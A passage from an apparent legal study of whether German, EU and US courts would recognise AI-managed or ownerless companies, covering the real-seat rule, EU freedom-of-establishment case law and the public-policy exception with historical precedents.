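The law firm ADVANT Beiten, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, takes a different view for DAOs. It considers a DAO's administrative headquarters "simply not identifiable" and would apply the law of whichever court hears the case. The two answers can be reconciled because the Hamburg presumption depends on a state of formation. Both test companies have one, but most DAOs exist only as code and were never formed under any state's law, as Guillaume (2024) notes in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations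 (DAOs) Before State Courts*. Sven Riva's proposal, which the LexTech Institute summarizes, would have Swiss courts treat a DAO's own code as its governing law and recognize it as a foreign company. This would solve the problem of location by letting founders write their own company law, which the real-seat rule exists to prevent.

The burden of proof could matter more than any of these theories. Mondaq's *Foreign Corporations in Germany* explains that the place of formation is initial evidence of the seat, but an opponent who raises serious doubt may shift the burden to the company, which is better placed to produce evidence. The Munich retailer lost in much the same way. An AI-run company might keep perfect records of every decision and still be unable to show that it made them in Argentina. A bank that wanted to avoid paying out a deposit would then only need to point to the warehouse,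 the contractor and the German postal address.

### The two test companies

If the court places the AI-managed company's seat in Hamburg, the company fails as a GmbH because it never entered the German register. It has one member, so under the 2026 judgment its warehouse, bank account and trademark would pass to that member along with its debts. The shareholder in that case was human, but the judgment's reasoning seems to extend to a member that is a company, as here. The court would then have to determine where the member has its own seat. If humans run the member from Buenos Aires, German law still recognizes it as a company, and its shareholders keep their limited liability. The AI agent would hold no office in any company that German law recognizes.

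The Hamburg court upheld what the directors had done because the company had clearly chosen them to act for it, even though German partnership law gives the power of representation to the members. That reasoning would not cover the AI agent's past contracts, because the agent, unlike the directors, cannot hold such authority. A court would probably have to treat those contracts as the member's own acts, performed with a tool.

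A company without owners is a harder case. It could be a Cayman Islands foundation company, which can operate without members once it has been formed, according to UNCITRAL's *Exploratory work on decentralized autonomous organizations* (2026). It must have a board of directors and a licensed secretary in the islands, so for software to run the company, the directors would have to leave every decision to it. Judging by the Hamburg case, having a secretary there would not keep the company's seat in the Cayman Islands. If its daily business took place in Germany, German law would apply, but the company could not be treated as a partnership, which needs at least two partners, or as a sole trader's business, which needs an owner. A German foundation needs no members, but it requires official approval, which the company never sought.

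None of the German decisions deals with a company like this. Since 2002 the courts have reclassified foreign companies to avoid treating them as legally nonexistent, but every version of that solution has depended on finding a member. If two companies owned each other, as in Bayern's alternative, the reasoning would be circular, because each one's property would pass to the other.

### No finding about public policy

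The court can apply this analysis without deciding whether AI control is objectionable. In *Trabrennbahn*, the BGH declined to consider the quality of Swiss company law, although that law was highly developed. The Swiss corporation lost its status because it was not entered in the German register, and an AI-run company would lose its status for the same reason. If its founder then tried to form a GmbH, the founder would need a human director, like anyone else.

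This makes the rule useful to a forum that wants to keep out AI-run companies without condemning another state's law, but it also makes the rule imprecise. It would reclassify a human-run Argentine company managed from Hamburg in the same way, and it would largely not affect an AI-run company from Delaware or Ireland. The Hamburg court doubted whether the rule still protected anyone, since the English, Liechtenstein and Delaware companies that had once caused most concern were by then exempt. It applied the rule anyway because it thought the legislature or the BGH should decide whether to abandon it.

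The rule also doesn't block a company whose seat really is in a permissive state. If the ownerless company's directors and staff run its daily business from the Cayman Islands, a German court applies Cayman law and recognizes the company, even if its only valuable asset is a warehouse in Hamburg. The result may be the same even if the seat is in a state that bans AI managers. If Ohio enacted House Bill 469 and the same company were run from Columbus, the German court would look to Ohio law, including its conflict-of-laws rules. On the narrow reading of the bill, those rules would refer the court to Cayman law.

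## Companies formed in another EU member state

If the founder had formed the AI-managed company in Malta instead of Argentina, a German court could not deny that it exists merely because its management is in Hamburg. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives companies from member states the right to freedom of establishment, and EU law prevails over conflicting national law, including rules on recognition.

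Article 49 of the treaty prohibits restrictions on nationals of one member state who set up a business in another, directly or through a branch or subsidiary. Article 54 gives the same treatment to companies that are formed under a member state's law and have their registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the EU. Because a registered office is enough, a company can qualify with little more than an address in the state where it was formed.

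### Five cases on recognition

The European Court of Justice worked out what this means for recognition in a series of cases about companies run by humans. The first major one involved Mr. and Mrs. Bryde, a Danish couple who owned an English company called Centros. They had never paid in its £100 of share capital, its registered office was a friend's home, and it had never traded. In 1992 Mrs. Bryde asked the Danish authorities to register a branch, which would carry on all of the company's business. The authorities refused because the couple were avoiding Denmark's minimum capital requirement of 200,000 kroner, and nobody in the case denied that they were. In *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs* (1999), the court held that the refusal violated freedom of establishment. Founders may choose the member state whose company law seems least restrictive to them, even if the company does no business there.

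Denmark had accepted that Centros existed, but German courts went further in *Überseering* (2002). Überseering, a company registered in the Netherlands since 1990, sued a German builder for defective work on its property in Düsseldorf. Two Germans had since bought all its shares, and the lower courts found that its real seat had moved to Germany. They concluded that, under the real-seat rule, it had no legal capacity and could not sue. The European Court of Justice held that Germany had to recognize the capacity that Überseering had under Dutch law. It accepted that protecting creditors, minority shareholders, employees or tax revenue could justify some restrictions on foreign companies, but not a complete denial of legal capacity, which would negate freedom of establishment.

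The Netherlands took a gentler approach. It recognized Inspire Art, a British company that dealt in art from Amsterdam, but a Dutch statute classed the company as "formally foreign" because it did almost all its business in the Netherlands. A formally foreign company had to have the Dutch minimum capital, and its directors were personally liable if it did not. In *Inspire Art* (2003), the Court rejected both rules. It also held that the Netherlands could not require branches to disclose more than the EU directive on branches provided for.

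In *Polbud* (2017), a Polish company moved its registered office to Luxembourg to become a Luxembourg company, but a Polish court refused to remove it from the register because it had not gone through liquidation. The Court of Justice held that freedom of establishment covers such a conversion even if the company's business stays where it is, and that compulsory liquidation went further than necessary. A German company could therefore become a Maltese company, appoint an AI manager if Maltese law allowed one, and keep its warehouse in Hamburg. EU legislation has since required the state of departure to block conversions with an abusive or fraudulent purpose.

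The most recent of the five cases, *Edil Work 2* (2024), comes closest to the problem of AI managers because it concerned who could act for a company. According to Harneys' *EU Court of Justice rules on national law application for cross-border companies* (2024), an Italian company moved its registered office to Luxembourg in 2004 and became STE, while its main asset, a castle, stayed in Italy. STE's director gave broad powers to a general agent, who sold the castle in 2012. STE then sued to undo the sale, arguing that the delegation was invalid under Italian law.

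EAPIL's *A Conflict-of-Laws Rule for Companies at Last?* (2024) explains that Italy's statute on private international law applied Italian law to any company with its administration in Italy. The Court held that Italy could not do this automatically, because STE's managers would have had to comply with two sets of rules, which would make moving to another member state less attractive. Gilles Cuniberti objected in a reply to the post that Luxembourg also uses the real-seat rule, so STE would probably have faced only Italian law. This is a good criticism of the Court's reasoning, but the ruling is still binding. RDIPP's *The Italian Supreme Court on EU freedom of establishment for companies* (2025) reports that the dispute returned to the Italian Supreme Court, which gave judgment in May 2025.

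If STE had appointed an AI agent, it would have been in a very similar position to the AI-managed company. *Edil Work 2* therefore suggests that Maltese law would normally determine whether the AI agent could lease out the Hamburg warehouse.

### Could Germany justify a ban?

Suppose that Malta passed a law like Delaware's draft and Germany enacted a ban like Ohio's. Germany then refused to recognize the AI-managed company. Under the test in *Centros*, a restriction on freedom of establishment is lawful only if it meets four conditions:

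1. It applies without discrimination.
2. It serves an overriding public interest.
3. It is suitable for achieving that aim.
4. It goes no further than necessary.

Germany could probably satisfy the first condition by applying its ban to German and foreign companies alike.

The second condition depends on the reason for the ban. The Court has accepted the protection of creditors, employees and minority shareholders as overriding interests. A rule meant to ensure that somebody can pay for harm fits fairly well, since an injured visitor who wins damages becomes a creditor. The Court could accept other interests, but a bare objection to software running companies would be much harder to justify, and Germany would have to explain what harm it was trying to prevent.

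The suitability requirement could be harder to meet. Denmark failed it because it admitted that it would have registered the branch if Centros had done some business in England, even though Danish creditors would have been just as exposed. Germany would have a similar problem if it denied recognition to a Maltese company for openly naming an AI system as its manager, while German law allowed a GmbH to have a human director who approved whatever such a system proposed. The risk to creditors could be much the same either way.

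Outright refusal to recognize the company would almost certainly fail the necessity test. In *Centros*, the Court noted that creditors knew they were dealing with an English company, and that Denmark could have let public creditors obtain guarantees instead. Germany's position is worse, because under *Überseering* even legitimate aims cannot justify denying a company legal capacity.

Recognizing the company but refusing to accept its AI manager would be easier to defend, though *Edil Work 2* is still an obstacle. The Court objected that the Italian rule applied in every case, whether or not creditors, employees or minority shareholders suffered. A general ban on AI managers would also apply regardless of whether these groups were harmed.

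But the Court does not always require proof that harm has occurred. In *Halmer* (2024), an Austrian company had bought a majority of the shares in a German law firm, and the firm lost its admission to the Bar because German law did not allow purely financial investors to own such shares. The Court upheld the German rule as protecting lawyers' independence, without requiring evidence that the investor had interfered in the firm's work. Germany could argue that AI managers also create a risk that it may address before any harm occurs. The argument would be stronger for an AI system running a law firm or a hospital than for one renting out a warehouse.

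Commentators give slightly different descriptions of what *Edil Work 2* leaves to the host state. The abstract of *Immovable Castles, Movable Companies and the Real Seat Criterion in Troubles* refers to an exception for overriding mandatory provisions. EAPIL warns that the "overriding interests" of EU treaty law are not the same as overriding mandatory rules in private international law. Even if Germany labeled the ban an overriding mandatory rule, it would therefore still have to show that the ban met the four conditions.

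### A responsible human for local business

In *Centros*, the Court distinguished rules on forming companies, which the Brydes had avoided, from rules on "the carrying on of certain trades, professions or businesses". This distinction could help a cautious member state. For example, if Germany required every warehouse operator to have a human in charge of fire safety, the rule would concern warehouses and apply to any company that ran one.

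Austria's trade law already has a requirement of this kind. A company that wants to carry on a regulated trade must appoint a manager who is responsible to the authorities for compliance with the trade rules. In *Clean Car* (1998), a company in Vienna had appointed a German who lived in Berlin, and the Austrian authorities rejected him because he did not live in Austria. The European Court of Justice found the residence condition incompatible with the free movement of workers. The court was not asked whether Austria could require a responsible manager at all, so it did not approve that requirement. The case still shows how such a rule can operate without affecting who sits on the company's board.

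This would be a modest burden for the AI-managed company. It could hire someone in Hamburg with power to stop dangerous work and deal with inspectors, while its AI agent kept choosing tenants and setting rents. The rule would probably survive a legal challenge if that person could live anywhere in the EU and the duties matched a real risk. If Germany required the human to approve every decision, it would in substance replace the AI manager that Maltese law allowed, and *Edil Work 2* would again be a problem.

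A member state can hold directors of a company formed in another member state personally liable only in some cases. In *Inspire Art*, the Court rejected a Dutch rule that made directors liable because their company lacked the local minimum capital. But in *Kornhaas* (2015), it let Germany hold the director of an English company liable for payments made after the company became insolvent. That rule belonged to insolvency law and did not affect how the company was formed or whether it could set up in Germany. Such a rule would do little for a creditor of the AI-managed company, since its manager has no assets.

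Even a duty to disclose AI control could conflict with *Inspire Art*. Germany probably could not add "run by an AI system" to the facts that a branch must file if EU law does not include it. A general law requiring any business to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system would be easier to defend, because it would regulate how companies treat customers, not how they register branches.

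### Abuse and the treaty's public-policy clause

Germany could also argue that the founder was abusing EU law. *Centros* allows national courts to deny freedom of establishment to people who use it improperly or fraudulently, but the courts must judge the conduct case by case and on objective evidence. Incorporating in Malta to avoid the German ban would not be enough to show abuse, nor would doing all of the company's business in Hamburg. Evidence that the founder had set up the company to escape existing debts would be much stronger.

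Even in a case of fraud, the state cannot make a practice of refusing to register branches. It can act against the company, or against members who are using it to evade their obligations. An ownerless company has no members, so a member state has fewer of the alternatives that made the Danish refusal unnecessary. Germany would have a better argument for imposing strict conditions, such as compulsory insurance or a deposit, on an ownerless company than on the AI-managed company.

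The treaty also has its own exception in Article 52, which allows special treatment of foreign nationals on grounds of public policy, public security or public health. The Court interprets it narrowly and requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. In *Centros*, the Court held that protecting creditors did not fall within the exception.

*Omega* (2004) is the best precedent for a state that objects to AI control on principle. The city of Bonn had banned a game, run with equipment from a British company, in which players shot at one another with laser guns. German authorities regarded simulated killing for entertainment as a violation of human dignity. The Court accepted the ban even though Britain allowed the game, and it did not require all member states to share Germany's view. Germany could likewise argue that human control over property and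 business is a fundamental value.

The analogy to *Omega* is limited because human dignity is a constitutional principle in Germany and a general principle of EU law, while a rule against AI managers would be new and lack that standing. The Bonn ban also covered only the versions of the game in which players shot at people, and it did not affect the British supplier's legal existence. *Omega* would therefore give more support to a ban on AI control of a particularly sensitive activity than to refusing to recognize a company merely because it has an AI manager.

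### Would one permissive member state be enough?

Thomas Burri argues in *Free Movement of Algorithms* that one member state could open the whole internal market to companies run by algorithms by allowing them under its own company law, because freedom of establishment would oblige the other member states to accept them.

The cases support most of Burri's argument. *Centros* lets a founder choose the permissive state for its law, *Überseering* requires other states to accept that the company exists, and *Polbud* lets an existing company convert into one governed by the permissive state's law without moving its business. *Edil Work 2* strengthened the argument, because that law now normally also governs how the company delegates its management.

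But recognition alone does not guarantee access to the market. The Maltese company could sue its German bank, though German rules on particular trades would still apply to its activities. The case law also protects the company, not the algorithm. If Malta declared an AI system itself to be a legal person, Burri's conclusion would depend on whether that system counted as a company or other legal person under article 54, which the Court has never had to decide.

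A political response is also possible, since the Court pointed out in *Centros* that the EU can harmonize company law. A directive requiring every limited company to have a human director would stop one member state from setting the terms for the others. The EU has had little need for such a measure so far. Doré found in 2014 that the Court's decisions had not produced significant competition among European company laws, and that no "Delaware of Europe" had emerged. A state that wanted AI-run companies could legally export them, but the history of ordinary companies suggests that other states might not rush to copy it.

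### A company without owners

Article 54 covers companies under civil or commercial law, including cooperatives, and "other legal persons governed by public or private law", except those that are non-profit-making. It does not mention members or shareholders, so whether an ownerless company counts as "formed" depends mainly on the law of the member state where its founder registered it.

In *Daily Mail* (1988), as Gabassi recounts in *Italian and European Company Law*, an investment holding company wanted to transfer its central management to the Netherlands and needed consent under its own national law. The Court held that companies exist only by virtue of national law, which determines how they are formed and how they function. Freedom of establishment therefore cannot revive a company that its home state has dissolved for losing its members. But if the home state allows a company to continue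 without members, a host state has no obvious basis in article 54 for adding a membership requirement.

The exclusion of non-profit bodies is a more serious obstacle. The ownerless company makes profits but has nobody to distribute them to. It falls outside article 54 if "non-profit-making" means that a body does not distribute profits, but qualifies if the term means that a body does not carry on business for gain. The second reading seems better, since freedom of establishment concerns economic activity, and a landlord that reinvests its rents is still engaged in it.

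A Dutch foundation, or *stichting*, for example, has no members and may run a business, but it must have a board. If the board left every decision to software, *Edil Work 2* suggests that Dutch law would ordinarily determine whether this was allowed. A German court that doubted the arrangement would have to examine Dutch law before relying on German law.

### Companies from outside the EU

A Delaware or Argentine company cannot rely on article 54, because it was not formed under the law of a member state. Moving its headquarters to Malta would not change this unless it also converted into a Maltese company. Coming from a country whose company law is similar to the EU's is not enough either, as the court held for a Swiss company in *Trabrennbahn*. An American company may, however, have rights under a separate treaty between the United States and the member state concerned.

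Either company could try to form a subsidiary in a member state. The subsidiary would be a company from that state, whatever its owner's nationality. In *Xella* (2023), Hungary's government blocked a Hungarian company from buying a quarrying business. The buyer belonged to a group with a parent company in Bermuda, but the Court still applied freedom of establishment. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice rules ensuring supply to construction sector at regional level* reports that securing regional supplies of gravel, sand and clay could not justify the restriction.

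Suppose an AIC wanted to own the Hamburg warehouse through a GmbH. German authorities would first have to decide whether to recognize the AIC as a shareholder. If they refused, the AIC could form the subsidiary in a more accommodating member state and have it buy the warehouse. Germany would then be dealing with an EU company. The AIC would not gain a right to recognition in Germany, and the subsidiary would have to follow its home state's rules on directors. In many member states, it would therefore need a human director, although its shareholder would still have an AI manager.

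### The proposed EU Inc.

On March 18, 2026, the European Commission proposed an optional form of limited company, the EU Inc., which founders could use in every member state. Article 42 of the proposal, *The 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (2026), would require one or more directors, all natural persons, at least one of whom must live in the EU. Under article 43, directors could delegate their powers to "individuals" who observe the same legal obligations, which seems to rule out formally delegating them to an AI agent.

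The proposal has no similar rule for shareholders. Natural or legal persons can form an EU Inc., and a single shareholder is enough. The shareholders' general meeting can appoint and dismiss directors and give them binding instructions that comply with the rules governing the company. A director who acts on a lawful resolution of the meeting is not liable to the company for the resulting loss.

An AI system could use these powers without joining the board. If the AI-managed company became the sole shareholder of an EU Inc., its AI agent could decide how to vote, and the human director would have to carry out the resulting instructions. The business register would publish the sole shareholder's name, but the proposal does not require the register to record whether software makes the shareholder's decisions. The human director would still owe duties of care and good faith, so blindly following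 the software's informal suggestions would give the director less protection than following a valid resolution.

Registering such a company with standard articles of association would take no more than 48 hours and cost at most €100, and there would be no minimum capital. Article 3 would require other member states to recognize the company's legal personality. They could still examine applications to register branches for fraud or abuse, and article 40 requires each branch to disclose its permanent representatives.

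The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026) announced on October 23 that member states' governments had adopted their negotiating position, and Bonini's *28esimo regime, il Consiglio dà più prerogative e più tempo agli Stati* (2026) reported the same day that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. Even if the requirement for human directors survives, it will apply only to companies that choose the new form. EAPIL's *The Proposed Regulation for an EU Inc. Corporate Legal Framework* (2026) notes that the EU Inc. would exist alongside national company forms, so a member state could still create its own form with an AI manager.

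## The public-policy exception and how courts have used it

If EU law does not require recognition, a court can still use the public-policy exception to refuse to apply the law of the state where a company was formed, because the result would offend a fundamental principle of the forum. Unlike a refusal under the real-seat rule, this requires the court to explain what is wrong with applying the foreign law. The decided cases concern bodies such as a railroad promoter, a family foundation and a Hindu temple, so they bear on AI-run companies only by analogy.

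### Three versions of the test

The best-known American version of the exception comes from a wrongful-death case. Quimbee's *Loucks v. Standard Oil Co. of New York* recounts that negligent Standard Oil employees killed Everett Loucks in Massachusetts. Loucks and his family lived in New York, where the company was also based, and his estate sued there under a Massachusetts statute. The statute set damages between $500 and $10,000 according to the employer's blame, while New York compensated families for their losses. In 1918 Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, allowed the claim. He reasoned that a court should refuse a foreign claim only if enforcing it would violate "some fundamental principle of justice, some prevalent conception of good morals" or some deep-rooted tradition of the common good, and that a mere difference between two states' laws did not meet that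 standard.

Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) makes this a general rule. A court will not hear a claim under foreign law if enforcing it would be contrary to the forum's "strong public policy". The word "strong" matters because, under the Restatement, courts should give up many of the forum's ordinary rules. For example, under Section 139 (in *Excerpts from the 2nd Restatement*), a court should normally admit evidence that the most closely connected state would admit, even if the forum's own law makes it privileged. It should exclude the evidence only if admitting it would offend a strong policy of the forum.

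Section 90 fits the test companies imperfectly because it concerns claims that arise under foreign law. If the ownerless company sues its bank in Columbus, Ohio law probably governs the account, so only the claimant is foreign. American courts have relied on comity to decide what foreign corporations may do, and Justice Harlan, writing for the US Supreme Court, stated the usual rule in *Christian Union v. Yount*. A foreign corporation may use its powers in another state unless that state forbids it by a direct enactment or by a public policy deduced from the general course of the state's legislation or the settled decisions of its highest court.

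Harlan's formula seems easier to satisfy than Cardozo's, because a few consistent statutes might amount to a general course of legislation without expressing a deep-rooted tradition. An Ohio judge who wanted to refuse recognition would therefore do better to start from *Yount*, and the company's lawyers from *Loucks*.

Germany's public-policy exception is in Article 6 of the Introductory Act to the Civil Code. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *Which country's law applies?*, a court must not apply a foreign provision if doing so would be manifestly incompatible with the fundamental principles of German law, meaning the basic principles of justice. Such incompatibility generally consists of a serious violation of rights guaranteed by the German constitution. A company does not clearly violate any of these rights just by letting software choose its tenants. Germany's requirement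 that a GmbH have a human director is an ordinary rule of company law, and a breach of it would not obviously meet this standard.

### What a court has to decide

A court has to decide how fundamental the forum's principle is, how closely the dispute is connected with the forum, and whether the objection is to the foreign rule itself or to its result in this case.

American scholars once disagreed about how much disapproval the exception should express. Herbert Goodrich and others held that applying a foreign rule does not mean judging it, since the court accepts only that the rule is the right one for that transaction. Arthur Nussbaum replied that this generosity becomes absurd when the foreign law is plainly directed against the forum's interests. The stated purpose of Delaware's draft bill is a supervised trial in Delaware, so the bill is not directed against Ohio. Nussbaum's objection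 would be stronger against a state that licensed AI-run companies only for use elsewhere.

The connection with the forum matters because a state has less reason to object to events that have little to do with it. According to the European e-Justice Portal, Article 6 applies only if the case has a domestic connection. Suppose the AI-managed company sells software from Delaware to a single customer in Ohio, who refuses to pay. Ohio has little interest in who manages the company, but it would have much more if the company ran a warehouse in Columbus and Ohioans owned its member. Even a close connection is not enough by itself for a court to refuse to apply foreign law. In *Loucks*, the family and the defendant were all from New York, and the New York court still applied the Massachusetts statute.

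The 1965 resolution of the Institut de Droit International would allow a court to exclude foreign company law only because of its result "in a given case". A California court looked at the result in this way in 1948, when it decided who should inherit the estate of Dalip Singh Bir. Two women in India claimed to be his widows, because both had married him under a law that permitted polygamy. Although California did not allow polygamous marriages, the court let the women share the estate, because dividing a dead man's money between them did not bring polygamy into California.

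A court could treat the ownerless company the same way. Letting it withdraw the balance of its own bank account would give it very little new power over anyone in the forum. The foreign law would be the same if the company asked to be registered as the owner of an apartment building, but registration would have a larger effect because the tenants could never reach a human landlord.

The court also has to identify which foreign rule it is refusing to apply. One rule creates the company, and another lets an AI agent manage it. If the rule allowing AI management offends public policy, the court can disregard the agent's appointment and still accept that the company exists. The exception would therefore rarely justify denying the existence of a company that has a member. An ownerless company is more likely to be denied recognition, because the offending rule could be the one that lets it continue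 without members. If the court refuses to apply that rule, it may have to conclude that the company no longer exists.

### Two conventions and a narrower exception

Specialists tried to limit this power in treaties on company recognition. Article 8 of the 1956 HCCH convention allows a state to set aside any of the convention's provisions on grounds of public policy, without limiting those grounds. A treaty between France and Germany in the same year was a little more specific. Each country would recognize the other's companies unless something in their formation or object was contrary to its public policy, but a protocol made each country the sole judge of its reasons.

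The six original members of the European Economic Community signed a much stricter convention in 1968. The *Verdrag betreffende de onderlinge erkenning van vennootschappen en rechtspersonen* (1968), published in the Tractatenblad, the official Dutch treaty series, includes the text and a report by Berthold Goldman, who chaired the drafting group. Under Article 9, a state can refuse to apply the convention only if the company's object, its purpose or the activity it actually carries on is contrary to public policy. The company's formation is no longer a ground for refusal.

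Goldman explains that the article was meant to stop a state from refusing recognition because it objected to the home state's rules on how a company is formed or how it functions. Who manages a company is plainly part of how it functions. Under this text, a state could have refused to recognize a company that smuggled weapons, but probably not one that rented out warehouse space through an AI agent.

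A forum court might answer that decision-making by AI is an activity the company actually carries on. This seems strained for a warehouse company, because its activity is renting out space and the AI agent is the means of doing it. The argument would be more plausible for a company whose product is the AI system's decisions, such as medical diagnoses or verdicts in private disputes.

Article 9 also contains a clause on companies with one member. German and Dutch law allowed a company to continue after its membership had fallen to one, while some of the other signatories' laws did not. According to Goldman's report, French courts accepted such a company if the foreign law that governed it did, but Belgian courts considered the foreign rule contrary to public policy. The convention followed the French approach, providing that if a company can legally exist with one member under the law that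 formed it, no other state may treat it as contrary to public policy for that reason alone.

The clause would protect the AI-managed company, which has one member. Its effect on the ownerless company is less clear, but it probably does not exclude that company from protection. Goldman presents the clause as one application of the general rule against objecting to another state's rules on formation and functioning. That rule would still cover a company with no members, although nobody drafting it in the 1960s had such a company in mind. A court could nonetheless infer from the clause that the drafters accepted companies with one member but would not have accepted companies with none.

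The drafters also wanted to include bodies that did not aim to make profits for their members, such as some state enterprises and research companies. They therefore replaced the Community treaty's reference to profit-making with a test of economic activity normally carried on for payment. Bodies that took the form of a company did not have to meet that test. This supports the view that an ownerless company would not fall outside European law merely because it has nobody to pay dividends to.

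The convention gave states other means of controlling foreign companies. Under Article 7, a state could deny a foreign company particular rights that it also denied to its own companies of a corresponding type, provided that the foreign company could still hold rights, make contracts and go to court. Under Article 4, a state could declare that it would apply its own mandatory rules to companies with their real seat on its territory. A state with a ban on AI managers could have used such a declaration to enforce the ban against a foreign company run from within its borders. It would have had to make the declaration by the time it ratified the convention, so founders would have known whether its mandatory rules would apply to them.

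Neither convention is in force. The HCCH treaty still needs two more ratifications. The 1968 convention required all six signatories to ratify it. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Mutual Recognition of Companies and Legal Persons*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that five did so between 1970 and 1973 and that the Netherlands never did. Courts can therefore use a wider exception than Article 9 would have allowed, although in Europe freedom of establishment limits this.

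### Companies that could not operate at home

Some of the firmest American refusals to recognize companies from other states involved companies whose charters allowed them to do business only outside the state that chartered them. In *Land Grant Railway & Trust Co. v. Board of County Commissioners* (1870), the Supreme Court of Kansas considered a company that had begun as the New York and California Vineyard Company. Its Pennsylvania charter let it do business anywhere except in Pennsylvania. By 1870 it was building railroads in Kansas, and it asked the court for an order against the commissioners of Coffey County.

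The court praised the railroads but refused the order. It held that Pennsylvania could not create a company for the sole purpose of acting where Pennsylvania had no authority, so the company had no valid existence anywhere. Comity did not require Kansas to treat the company better than Pennsylvania had. The judges would have been more generous to a company with some business at home. They said, for example, that New York and California might allow a Pennsylvania company to own vineyards there if it supplied Pennsylvanians with wine.

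The Supreme Court of Oklahoma (1903) relied on that decision in *Myatt v. Ponca City Land and Improvement Co.*, a dispute over one lot in a new town. In 1893 the town's promoters persuaded settlers to build there by promising to sell them the lots at cost plus $2. John Myatt built a store, and the land under it rose in value from about $1 to $2,000. The promoters then traveled to Kansas, recruited three residents who had no real interest in the business, and formed a Kansas corporation to deal in land in Oklahoma Territory. The corporation filed its papers in Oklahoma and later claimed Myatt's lot.

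The court refused to let the corporation take the lot. It would have accepted a Kansas company that needed some Oklahoma land for a business in Kansas. But this company's charter authorized no business in Kansas, and the court thought that recognizing it would let the Kansas legislature make law for Oklahoma. An Illinois court later pointed out that the promoters could not have formed an Oklahoma corporation for the same business, which is why they had gone to Kansas.

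The Illinois case shows how far courts have since moved from these decisions. A Delaware corporation existed solely to own one office building in East St. Louis, Illinois. After its founder died, two of his heirs argued that the corporation had never come into existence and that they therefore owned a share of the building. An electricity company joined them to escape its 15-year lease. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected the argument because the corporation could have signed every lease and paid every bill from its office in Dover, Delaware. It added that owning an office building was a lawful purpose for an Illinois corporation, and it feared that deciding otherwise would cause great confusion in business. North Carolina's highest court had already accepted a New York company formed to mine gold in North Carolina, reasoning that the practice was too common to question.

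Modern offshore companies make the Kansas rule look even more dated. A 1984 British Virgin Islands statute barred international business companies from doing business with local residents, yet courts elsewhere have routinely treated such companies as legal persons. A court would now find it difficult to refuse recognition merely because the AI-managed company owns a single warehouse in Columbus and nothing in Delaware.

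*Myatt* could still matter if Ohioans formed the company in Delaware to avoid an Ohio ban. The analogy depends on what the ban covers. In *Myatt*, local companies could not engage in the business itself. Any Ohio company may own a warehouse, and the bill would only prevent it from having an AI manager.

### A Texas trust and a Liechtenstein foundation

A Massachusetts business trust pools investors' money without forming a corporation. Trustees own and run the business. Investors hold transferable certificates and, at least in Massachusetts, can avoid personal liability if the trustees are truly in control. The Texas Supreme Court's *Thompson v. Schmitt* (1925) shows how Texas reacted when its residents used the form.

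Three men in Houston set up the Dixie Co-Operative Mail Order House under a declaration of trust, which provided that neither they nor the certificate holders would be liable for the business's debts. The business failed owing money to a supplier, who sued W. L. Thompson. Thompson was the trust's landlord and held about $1,500 of its certificates, but he had no part in running it. The court found a partnership despite the word "trust", because the investors had supplied capital to a business that others ran for their profit. Partners could not escape liability to outsiders through an agreement among themselves.

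The case is weaker evidence on recognition than it first appears, because the Mail Order House was a Texas business, not one created under another state's law. It does show what can lead a court to disregard an entity's form. Investors wanted a corporation's protection without meeting Texas's conditions for it, and a creditor went unpaid. An AIC is better placed because a statute would grant its limited liability and require it to hold capital. The memberless LLC is closer to what the Houston trustees tried, because its permanence depends on a founder's private agreement.

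A 2010 ruling by the Düsseldorf Court of Appeal comes closer to a true public-policy refusal. A Liechtenstein foundation normally owns its assets independently of its founder, but this founder had kept full power over the assets and used the foundation to hide money from the German tax authorities. The court refused under Article 6 to recognize the foundation as a separate legal person.

The defect in Düsseldorf was that the founder had given nothing up. A court could reason in much the same way about the ownerless company if its founder secretly kept the passwords and could empty its bank account at will. If the founder really had withdrawn, the ruling would be a poor precedent. The more completely software controls the company, the less it resembles a place for a person to hide money, so a forum that objects to AI control would need a different reason to refuse recognition.

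### Unfamiliar bodies that courts accepted

English courts have accepted a stranger claimant than either test company: a ruined Hindu temple in Tamil Nadu. In *Bumper Development v. Commissioner of Police* (1991), the temple was one of the claimants to a bronze figure of the god Shiva that had come from it. A Canadian company had bought the figure in good faith, and the London police seized it while it was in Britain for restoration. Indian law treats a temple as a legal person that can own property and sue through a human representative, but English law has no such category.

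The Court of Appeal let the temple sue and upheld its claim to the bronze. The judges relied on comity and saw no offense to English public policy in letting a religious institution recover what belonged to it under the law of its own country. The temple was a ruin and had no shareholders or members. The decision is therefore good authority against refusing to recognize an ownerless company merely because English law has no equivalent. It is less helpful on control, because a human being spoke for the temple and Indian courts could supervise that person.

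A 2009 Swiss decision is closer to the problem of a statutory ban. The Swiss legislature had considered and rejected family foundations that simply pay for relatives' upkeep, so they cannot be created under Swiss law. Liechtenstein law allows them. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that a Liechtenstein foundation of this kind had legal capacity in Switzerland, because the Swiss prohibition was not an overriding rule that also applied to foreign foundations.

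One-person companies, by contrast, gained acceptance through legislation. The Belgian objection that Goldman described lost its basis once a 1989 European Community directive required member states to provide for single-member companies or an equivalent. Legislation also made the LLC ordinary. Wyoming passed the first LLC statute in 1977, and for more than a decade most states had nothing similar. Lawyers worried that a court in one of those states might treat a Wyoming LLC as a partnership and make its members pay its debts. By the late 1990s every state had an LLC statute with provisions on foreign LLCs, so the courts had little need to settle the question.

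Both histories suggest that a court should hesitate before declaring a new kind of company contrary to public policy, because its legislature may adopt the same form a few years later. AI-run companies differ in that a forum with a ban like Ohio's would have considered AI managers and rejected them, whereas most states in 1980 had not considered the LLC at all.

### Why some failed and others did not

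Evasion explains more of these results than unfamiliarity does. The Oklahoma promoters and the founder in the Düsseldorf case were local people who used another jurisdiction's entity to escape a rule that bound them at home. The temple had belonged to India for centuries, and nobody was using it to evade a rule. Only the temple succeeded, although it was much stranger than a Kansas land company.

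Evading a local rule is not enough by itself for a court to refuse recognition. The Swiss court accepted the Liechtenstein maintenance foundation even though it gives its founder what Swiss law withholds. Where courts did refuse, refusal also protected someone. Without it, Myatt would have lost the land under his store, the Houston supplier would have gone unpaid, and the German treasury would have lost its tax. But in East St. Louis, refusal would have harmed the lenders and tenants who had relied on the company. A court is most likely to refuse when local people have avoided a rule and recognition would harm those whom the rule protects.

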